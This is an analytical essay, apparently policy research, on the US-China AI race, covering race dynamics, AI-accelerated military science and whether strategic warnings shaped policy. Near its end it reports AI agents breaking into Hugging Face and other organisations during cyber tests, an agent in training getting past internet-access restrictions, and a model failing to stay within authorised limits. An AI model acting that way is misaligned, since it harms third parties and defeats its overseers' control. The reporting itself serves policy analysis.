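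Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND, also consider an all-out race dangerous for the United States, but they would deter conflict differently, by making the whole system of AI development more resilient. In the earlier example, this would help by reducing an attack's chance of success. But a leader that no longer feared sabotage could race more freely, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to stay vulnerable.

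### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race by accepting two assumptions of people who favour one. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. Without that advantage, coming second would be tolerable. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. If they did not, they might not be racing at all. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions, which they do not themselves claim are true, should also expect three dangers.

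The first danger is war. A Chinese government that understood the stakes would see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence. It might think a limited attack, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons, less dangerous than letting the project finish. The United States could avoid this risk if China did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no need to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres, energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to spend time on safety.

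Better security would not remove the problem. It could stop China from keeping up by stealing the research, but that would give China more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to military conflict. This is weak evidence, because players in a game can start a war without anyone dying.

The second danger is losing control. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. The system would also have to improve extremely quickly to give its owner a decisive advantage before rivals could catch up or intervene, which would leave little time to check whether the methods for controlling it still worked. If the assumption behind the race is correct, a loss of control is therefore both more harmful and more likely.

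Evidence that a few months' lead would be decisive is also evidence that AI would be improving too fast for anyone to control it reliably. The risks of permanent defeat and loss of control are therefore linked, although people who argue for speed often treat them as separate. An official who raises the estimate of one should usually raise the other too.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would knowingly accept a risk above 10 per cent of losing control of AI if defeat seemed unbearable. They contrast this with the first atomic test, which some scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. If the United States and China each ran an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19 per cent.

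The third danger is that even a controlled superintelligence would concentrate power. The company, project leader or government agency that controlled it would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would increase this danger because the work would be fast and hidden from public scrutiny. A government could try to divide control among several institutions, but designing and testing such an arrangement would also take time.

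Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to people who want to race because they expect a decisive advantage. It does not apply to David Sacks's commercial idea of winning, or to a Genesis Mission project to find better batteries. They say that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Someone who accepted all three dangers could still believe that a Chinese monopoly would be worse.

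### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is possible because each state would prefer mutual restraint to a race. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to race only if it expects its rival to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits their description only if the column player's score comes first.) If a state thinks there is a probability *r* that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10*r* and racing is worth 1 + *r*, so holding back is better when *r* is above one in nine. They conclude that verification would not need to be close to perfect.

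In these numbers, holding back while a rival races is only slightly worse than both sides racing. But the argument's own premise is that a rival with superintelligence could dominate everyone else, so the value of holding back alone should be much lower.

| Value of holding back alone | Value of mutual racing | Trust in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11% |
| −50 | 1 | 86% |
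| −50 | −40 | 56% |

The last row fits their view best, because they consider both defeat and the race itself disastrous. Even then, each state would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to be doing the same. Restraint is still possible, but it needs much better verification than their example suggests.

They are fairly optimistic about verification. Arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses of a technology and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. A superintelligence project would need unusually large data centres, and governments would not yet depend on its product. So a treaty limited to such projects should be easier to verify than one that covered all AI. They concede that verification would become harder if developers learned to split training between many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall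 and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that restraint could be in a state's own interest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Leonard Dung contributed to that paper, to *Against racing to AGI* and to the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so the three are not independent.

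### The case that racing is safer

The period before anyone has AGI might be dangerous, because governments would be guessing at each other's progress. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays commissioned with RAND, presents experts' views on whether that ambiguous period or the race itself is more dangerous. One contributor, the political scientist Sarah Kreps, argues that faster development of AGI could improve strategic stability.

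A shorter period of uncertainty would leave less time for a crisis, but racing could also make each month more dangerous. If racing cut the period in half, it would reduce the total danger only if the danger in each month less than doubled. A race that made both sides more secretive and more afraid could easily at least double the monthly danger. The danger also might not end when one country reached AGI, since its rival might then feel the most pressure to attack.

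### Slowing down while staying ahead

Some people want to slow AI development without letting China take the lead. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had argued in a 2024 essay, which Katzke and Futerman criticise, that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

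A country can slow down and still stay ahead if its lead is large enough. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to build a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it when it needed more time for safety. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the lead would shrink by one month every two months. At that rate, the three-to-six-month lead that Bessent claimed in April would last six months to a year. It would last longer if Chinese companies depended on copying American models, because they would slow down too.

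Supporters of acceleration object to giving up any of the American lead. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States would stay ahead of China. On this view, a country that slows down for safety is certain to give its rival time, but may never need the protection it gains. The objection is strongest if the lead is only a few months and China will not slow down.

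Opponents of racing such as Katzke and Futerman argue that promises of lasting military superiority give China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States had superintelligence, and that it would then either accept American safety rules or lose a war in which American losses would be bearable. They say he also assumes that the American government would use its lead to work on safety, but they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

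In the earlier example, a slower pace makes abrupt gains less likely, which gives the weaker state less reason to attack. A promise of permanent superiority can cancel that benefit, because the weaker state would still expect to end up at its rival's mercy. Beijing would find it hard to tell whether an American government was keeping its lead for safety or for domination. American leaders could reduce China's fear by accepting limits on how they would use the lead, but China would need a way to verify that they were complying.

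## Whether AI is speeding up militarily useful science

People who want to race and people who want to hold back mostly agree that AI could transform what armed forces can do. Whether it is already speeding up the science that armed forces need is a factual question. The scientists at Los Alamos answer it by comparing recent results with the pace of research before AI. Their approach is sensible, but their figures need some explanation.

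### The Los Alamos comparisons

Generous and colleagues first examine protein structure prediction. In a regular competition, teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent, or 0.8 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would have reached 80 per cent in about 2075. In 2020, AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement.

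The comparison relies on a straight line fitted to a period of slow progress. If accuracy had instead kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would have reached 80 per cent in about 2040. By that projection, AlphaFold was still about twenty years early, rather than fifty-five.

Decades of slow work measuring protein structures helped make AlphaFold's rapid progress possible. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of those structures that began at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The institute expects AI to speed up some sciences much less than others, because some fields still lack the data or instruments they need.

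For weather, Generous and colleagues use FourCastNet, a neural network that its developers reported to be 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation. If computers double in speed every 18 months, better hardware alone would take about 23 years (15.5 doublings) to match that speedup.

The figure of 45,000 applies only after developers have trained the network. Suppose training takes as much computing as 10,000 conventional forecasts. A laboratory that needs 100 forecasts should stay with the old method, but one that needs a million would use only about a hundredth of the computing with the network. A faster forecast is also not necessarily a better one.

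Generous and colleagues treat weather as representative of the complex simulations behind modern weapons, but weather forecasts can be checked against the actual weather every day. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so a fast model of a warhead would have to be trained largely on older simulations and would probably reproduce their errors.

### Nearly 400,000 new materials

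*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) announced nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds at once. Materials researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year, a rate at which 400,000 would have taken 160 years. The paper's system, GNoME, predicts which crystals would be stable, meaning that they would not break down into other compounds.

These are predictions, and some chemists were unimpressed. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. They matched each of ten randomly chosen database entries to a known crystal structure. GNoME's calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero, at which very similar metals can occupy separate, regular positions. At the temperatures chemists use to make these compounds, the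 metals would almost certainly mix, and the supposedly new crystal would be a variant of a known one.

More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in tiny quantities. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, though a weapons laboratory might be more interested in the plutonium compounds than Cheetham and Seshadri were. Removing all of these entries would reduce the 160 years by only about 17, so the doubts about novelty and usefulness matter much more.

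Later work is more favourable to GNoME on novelty. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) examined 5,000 of its published crystals. Only 3.6 per cent used a set of elements that appears in the experimental record since 1980, although most had ordinary proportions of atoms. So GNoME mostly puts unfamiliar combinations of elements into familiar structures. Google chose which crystals to publish, so they may not be typical.

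The predictions of stability are less certain than the headline number makes them seem. GNoME's developers recalculated 139,541 of the crystals with a different method. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (Aduru, 2026) found that about 13 per cent of these no longer counted as stable. The share ranged from 4 per cent for one group of metallic compounds to 31 per cent for one group of oxides. These figures measure disagreement between two calculations, either of which could be wrong about the real compound.

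Only laboratory work can settle the matter. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared GNoME's predictions, which by then numbered 554,054, with the main database of experimental structures and found seventeen that chemists had recently made. Chemists could presumably make many more if they tried, but a hundred laboratories each attempting one compound every working day would need about fifteen years to get through even the original list. In *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, Smit and Garcia (2026) argue that materials science can't simply copy AI's success in language and images because data are scarce and synthesis is difficult.

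GNoME may still prove valuable. Cheetham and Seshadri observe that most breakthroughs in materials come from exploring compounds that chemists already know, and GNoME gives chemists a longer list to explore. It has not yet led to 160 years' worth of progress in armour or heat shields.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can now make discoveries, and some of the best measurements of this ability. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, the proof-checking language. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems, and the best result they reported was from GPT-6 Astra, which solved two problems (3 per cent).

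By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI. That is a quarter of the list in about two months, which is surprisingly fast for problems that Bloom chose partly for their difficulty. The total doesn't show how many AI solved alone, but the benchmark itself tests every system on the same problems and counts its failures.

OpenAI's 6 October release is much larger and harder to interpret. The company published 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that cover 372 groups of related results. It gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted did not endorse the results.

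The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a formal proof in Lean.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had such proofs at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, with some serious errors. He wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, so that others could judge the model's success rate.

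The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Even if each manuscript counts as a separate result, the total is about 90 days of continuous work for one system, not counting failed attempts. If 400 manuscripts still needed a human check and each took an expert two weeks, one person would need about sixteen years to check them all. AI has shortened the search so much that verification now takes most of the time.

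Lean removes much of that work, but as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. Someone also has to check that the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions that Bloom, who keeps the list of problems, had missed.

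Most of this mathematics has no obvious military use. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model worked for 88 hours, and that formalisation and verification took another 17. Submarine designers use these equations, but the problem is to determine whether the solutions always stay well behaved, and an answer would not by itself make a submarine quieter.

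According to SiliconANGLE, one of ten results that OpenAI announced in August bears on lattice cryptography. Lattices are the basis of new encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. But a result about the mathematics behind an encryption scheme is still a long way from a method of breaking it.

### Reported results from the Genesis Mission

By 8 October 2026 the Genesis Mission had 297 projects in its first-year group, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The figure counts awards, and most of the projects have had little time to produce results. The Institute for Progress complained that the mission had 26 goals, while the Manhattan Project had one, and that few of the 26 had numerical targets. One exception is the goal of building nuclear reactors at least twice as fast and cutting their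 operating costs by more than half.

The most specific military result is Aires Tide, the test vehicle that Williams praised. The agency he runs, NNSA (2026), called it the first tangible demonstration of the mission's platform and said developing it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* describes five months of work that would normally take about two years. That is nearly five times faster, not seven, so the two speed figures may cover different parts of the work.

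AI accounted for only some of the saving. Engineers used it to design the vehicle's internal shape, place components and improve its resistance to heat and stress. A 3D printer then made the 11-foot body in less than six days. Printing can save a lot of time without any new science. Defense Daily's *Venom Prototype Flew 71 Days After Design Start* reports that two startups used digital design and 3D-printed parts to fly a jet-powered prototype 71 days after they began designing it.

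The comparison with two years may also make Aires Tide look better than it should, because Sandia describes it as a concept demonstrator "not for production", and a demonstrator can skip requirements that a weapon must meet. Sandia researchers dropped a half-size version from a balloon in May. Atrax, an earlier Sandia test, carried instruments on a rocket to help design the W93, a new submarine-launched warhead. It took about 18 months, partly because it did not have to resemble the final weapon, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*. The first scheduled flight test for the W93 itself was still about two years away.

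The laboratories also started work on Aires Tide in October 2025, a month before Trump launched the Genesis Mission, so the project is rather weak evidence about the mission. It is still good evidence that weapons engineers can build prototypes faster with AI and 3D printing.

### How expensive the results are to check

Claims about AI's contributions to science are easiest to assess when grouped by how much effort they take to check. The table runs roughly from least effort to most.

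| Result | What a first check needs | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof written in Lean | Computer time | Whether it answers the right question and matters |
| Predicted stable crystal | More calculation | Whether anyone can make it or use it |
| Weather forecast | A few days' wait | Whether the model can handle unprecedented weather |
| Protein structure | Laboratory measurement | Whether the knowledge leads to a drug or a weapon |
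| Test vehicle | A flight test | Whether the design would work as a weapon |
| Submarine detector | Trials at sea | Whether it would find a crew that is trying to hide |

The most impressive results of 2026 are in the top row, but most military technology belongs near the bottom. Codebreaking and cyber attack are the main exceptions, so these results support Generous and colleagues' fear of surprise more in those two areas than in new missiles or armour.

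### From a new compound to a missile

Suppose an AI system proposes a compound that could protect a very fast missile from heat. Chemists must then make it and measure its properties. Engineers must turn it into a part, build a missile around the part and test the missile. A factory must produce the material with few defects, and military units must learn to store, maintain and fire the weapon. The times below are invented, but a fifteen-year programme would not be unusual.

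| Stage | Assumed time | What AI has done so far |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | 3 years | Shortened it greatly where data are plentiful |
| Experiment | 2 years | Helped in some automated laboratories |
| Engineering | 4 years | Helped to produce prototypes faster |
| Production | 4 years | Little public evidence of a saving |
| Training | 2 years | Little public evidence of a saving |

Discovery takes 20 per cent of the time in this example, so making it instant would save 20 per cent, and the missile would arrive after twelve years instead of fifteen. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that Gil predicted in February 2026 that AI could accelerate research a hundredfold. Making discovery a hundred times faster would save 19.8 per cent. In general, if a stage takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes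 *s* times faster, the project takes 1 − *f* + *f*/*s* of its original time.

Making engineering five times faster, as Sandia claims for Aires Tide, would save 3.2 years, slightly more than making discovery instant would. A test vehicle like Aires Tide may therefore be better evidence of the future pace of weapons development than a proof of a famous conjecture. With both savings, the missile would take 8.8 years. Production and training would still take six years even if every earlier stage were instant.

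Much of the delay comes after discovery, as the Department of Energy recognizes. Its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* calls the gap between a discovery and a commercial product "the biggest challenge in industrial manufacturing". Two of the 26 challenges are to speed up the production and qualification of materials for nuclear deterrence and to connect weapon design more closely with production. Success in these two would matter more than identifying many more compounds.

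Buying AI also takes time. Williams told a conference that the NNSA could no longer have "a five- to seven-year procurement cycle" if it wanted to keep pace with industry, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The agency had only just authorised its first cloud system for secret nuclear data.

The limit on how much faster discovery can speed up a project is much higher for breaking a code. If finding the method takes 90 per cent of the time and using it takes the rest, instant discovery makes the whole project ten times faster.

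Faster discovery can also help even if no single weapon arrives sooner. A laboratory with a thousand good candidates can choose a better one than a laboratory with ten, so the missile that appears after twelve years may be better. A state with spare factories could also develop several weapons at once. The calculation puts a limit on how soon a new idea reaches the armed forces, but not on the number or quality of ideas.

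### Prediction without understanding

Kapoor and Narayanan worry that good predictions could prolong a wrong theory. In the extreme form of this worry, which Pruet and colleagues quote, a whole field could be "stuck in an intellectual rut" while its predictions kept improving. Similarly, astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions quite well by adding circles to their model, which gave them less reason to question it.

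GNoME shows how this could happen. The calculations behind it ignored the tendency of similar atoms to mix, and AI then applied the same simplification to hundreds of thousands of crystals. But it also shows how a field can avoid getting stuck. Cheetham and Seshadri published their criticism within five months, and GNoME's developers had released data that others could check for errors.

A navy may not need to understand why an AI submarine detector works, but it needs to know when the detector will fail, because an enemy who learns of it will deliberately create conditions that the system has never seen. Weather forecasters face no such adversary. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning may therefore apply more strongly to weapons than to most civilian science.

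People who expect science to accelerate sharply think gains in different parts of research will reinforce one another. According to Pruet and colleagues, these people expect AI to combine knowledge from fields that rarely interact, continuously recheck old results, and link hypotheses, experiments and analysis in one automated process.

Their case does not depend on large gains today. Suppose one cycle of research takes ten weeks: four for reading and planning, five for the experiment and one for analysis. If AI makes planning and analysis ten times faster, the cycle falls to five and a half weeks, and research goes 1.8 times faster. If robots then make the experiment ten times faster too, the cycle falls to one week, and research goes ten times faster. So AI's modest effect on laboratory science so far is consistent with a sudden jump later, if somebody automates the experiments. That would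 be hard for a submarine detector, which needs trials at sea.

### What would settle the question

The studies that Pruet and colleagues call for should measure the time from a well-defined question to a result that an independent laboratory has reproduced. For military research, they could measure the time from a proposal to a prototype that passes a test specified in advance. Counting papers, proofs or predicted crystals would not be enough, because AI makes all of these easy to produce.

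The Department of Energy could run such a study through the Genesis Mission. It could give the most capable AI systems to a randomly chosen half of a group of similar projects, and give the other half the same funding and ordinary software. Comparing funded projects with rejected ones would mix up the effects of AI and funding. The department would have to publish the failures and record how long each stage took, so that others could see whether AI had shortened the whole project or only moved the delay from generating ideas to testing them.

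Kapoor and Narayanan's warning needs a separate test. Researchers could choose questions on which unpublished experiments had already shown the accepted theory to be wrong, and measure how long teams with and without AI took to abandon it. If the teams with AI made better predictions but took longer to abandon the theory, the warning would be right. If they abandoned it sooner, and the time needed to reach a reproduced result kept falling as laboratories automated more of the work, the case for sharp acceleration would be much stronger. A single study could test AI at an early stage of its development, so the department would need to repeat it every year or two with newer systems.

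## Whether such warnings have changed policy

Critics argue that warnings of surprise and permanent loss lead governments and companies to put speed first. Showing that the warnings cause this requires more evidence than a warning and a policy appearing together. For example, a president who already dislikes regulation may talk about China only because the argument is popular.

The easiest way to check whether a warning changed policy is to look at timing, since a warning can't have caused a policy that a government had already adopted. Politicians' stated reasons also help, but private ones are more reliable because public ones are chosen to persuade people. The best evidence comes from decisions that leaders made when nobody had given the warning or when they didn't believe it. Such decisions are hard to find in the AI debate because talk of a race with China has been constant. The Cold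 War provides two better-documented cases, one where the warning was wrong and one where it was right.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. The next month, a panel of outside advisers gave President Eisenhower a secret study known as the Gaither Report. The panel warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. It recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, roughly half of it on fallout shelters. Newspapers soon obtained the report's main points.

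People began to speak of a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Estimates of Soviet strength varied widely and fell as the evidence improved.

| Year of estimate | Who made it | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist | 1,000 in 1961 |
| 1958 | US intelligence agencies | Possibly 500 in 1961, or at the latest in 1962 |
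| 1960 | US Air Force | 200 by mid-1961 |
| 1960 | Director of Central Intelligence | 150 by mid-1961 |
| 1960 | US Army and Navy | 50 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | US intelligence agencies | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | US intelligence agencies, using satellite photographs | 10 to 25 |

In 1960 the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a missile build-up, gave the highest official estimate of Soviet missile numbers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the alarm by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

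John F. Kennedy warned of a missile gap in the Senate in 1958 and again in his 1960 presidential campaign. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, made the same claim. Eisenhower doubted it because his U-2 spy planes had found no large deployment. But they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and he did not want to reveal the flights in order to win an argument. In August 1960 the first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. A year later US intelligence agencies had enough evidence to cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 missiles. The true number was probably about four, while the United States had several dozen.

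In February 1961 Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. In March Kennedy asked Congress to raise the planned fleet of Polaris submarines from 19 to 29 and to double the production capacity for Minuteman missiles. By 1967 the United States had 41 Polaris submarines and 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

How much of this the missile gap caused is still disputed. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would have built fewer weapons if it had known more in 1961 about Soviet plans. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the scholar Desmond Ball gave more weight to domestic politics, arguing that the figure of 1,000 depended heavily on what McNamara thought the Air Force and Congress would accept.

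Eisenhower's decisions give some idea of what would have happened without the warning. He did not believe in the gap, and he turned down the shelters and most of the other spending. He still sped up Polaris and arranged to send shorter-range missiles to Europe, though he planned fewer missiles than Kennedy. Kennedy did not cancel the build-up when the satellite count disproved the gap. The warning probably made the American arsenal larger and brought it forward, but it did not start the programme.

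### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb first. The commission's scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme. President Truman approved work on the bomb in January 1950, at a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. According to attendees, he asked whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and said that in that case he had no choice.

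Truman's decision is much better evidence that a warning changed policy than anything in the missile gap. It came soon after the warning, respected advisers had recommended the opposite, and Truman gave his reason in private.

The warning was also right. Soviet scientists had started work on such a weapon before Truman decided. They tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen explosion, and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design both, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

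Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and then caught up fairly quickly, relying on its very large atomic bombs in the meantime. Truman's advisers may therefore have overstated the harm of coming second, even if they were right about the surprise.

### Data centres and guardrails

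Trump and Bessent invoked China against opponents of data centres, but this may not have changed anything. Nobody has pointed to a project that went ahead because of what they said, and the companies had strong commercial reasons to build anyway. A fair test would compare how often local councils approved similar projects before and after their remarks.

It would also matter whether a rejected project was cancelled or built elsewhere. The Straits Times notes that China is building many of its new data centres in thinly populated parts of the north and north-west, so keeping pace with China need not mean building next to American suburbs.

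Trump has linked his opposition to AI rules more directly to the rivalry. In mid-September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month, after agreeing with Xi to set up an alert system for AI incidents, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

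But Trump has other reasons, some of them older. He revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, a week before DeepSeek's R1 caused alarm in Washington. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November 2026, he promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" and spoke mostly about prosperity, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reported that he said after the summit that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

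A president who held those views would probably resist most AI rules even if China had no AI industry. Talk of losing to China made his policy easier to defend, but there is little sign that it changed his mind.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. It removed the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

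This is the clearest recent case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company explicitly made its condition for pausing depend on competitors. The condition is also fairly hard to meet, since a company with a close rival would never have to pause, even though a close race is when it would be most tempted to cut corners.

The case is weaker evidence about the effect of warnings of strategic surprise, because ordinary commercial rivalry is enough to explain the change. Anthropic's nearest competitors are OpenAI and Google, and a company can fear losing customers to them without believing that any country's lead will be permanent. Anthropic does warn about China when it argues for export controls, so the two fears may have reinforced each other.

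### Pauses after security failures

Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies closest to the front of the race, both stopped work in the summer of 2026, so fear of losing did not rule out delay.

During a test of their cyber skills in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

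Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause. By 25 September OpenAI had paused again, after an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access. This time it announced a halt to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

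So the warnings did not prevent these pauses. Each company had just seen its own systems do something it had not authorised, and this evidently mattered more to it than a possible Chinese lead. A company whose agents attack strangers also faces lawsuits and investigations, so even managers who cared only about winning would have a reason to stop.

The pauses are weaker evidence about a long delay. Two weeks is between 8 and 15 per cent of the three-to-six-month lead that Bessent claimed in April, and OpenAI would have lost that much only if it had stopped all its work while Chinese developers continued at full speed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic halted all development. The argument about China would be strongest against a government request that every American company stop for six months, and no government has made one.

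### The White House accord and state laws

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

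Trump had dismissed guardrails two weeks earlier, and on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle" AI. The warnings did not stop him from endorsing some oversight, but they may have affected its form, since a voluntary accord lets a company abandon a control that turns out to slow it down. However, a president who simply disliked regulation would also have preferred a voluntary accord, and the companies had their own reasons to want one.

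State laws offer a cleaner comparison because legislators in California and New York heard much the same warnings. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's safety-testing bill, in September 2024, after the industry campaigned against it on the grounds that it would help China. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027.

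Warnings about China may have helped weaken these laws but did not prevent them. Newsom's stated reason for the veto may not have been his real one, because a governor might rather cite a technical objection than admit that a lobbying campaign had worked. But a legislature that believed a few months' delay could mean permanent defeat would have been very unlikely to pass a replacement within a year.

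### Talks with China

Critics also expect the rhetoric to hinder diplomacy, but the United States and China discussed AI at all three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026.

In Beijing in May, Bessent credited the American lead in AI for the planned protocol on powerful models. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that he also described his task as finding the combination of most innovation and highest safety, a more balanced aim than his September remarks suggest.

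In September the United States and China held their first formal dialogue on AI as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a meeting in Manhattan, Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump and Xi accepted the idea in Washington a few days later and agreed to hold another exchange by November. The two governments' statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed together, are almost identical except that the American one says "SI" and the Chinese one says "AI".

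An alert system could matter a good deal if one country's AI agents accidentally broke into the other's networks, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The government under attack would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered the break-in. But the leaders left the details open. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

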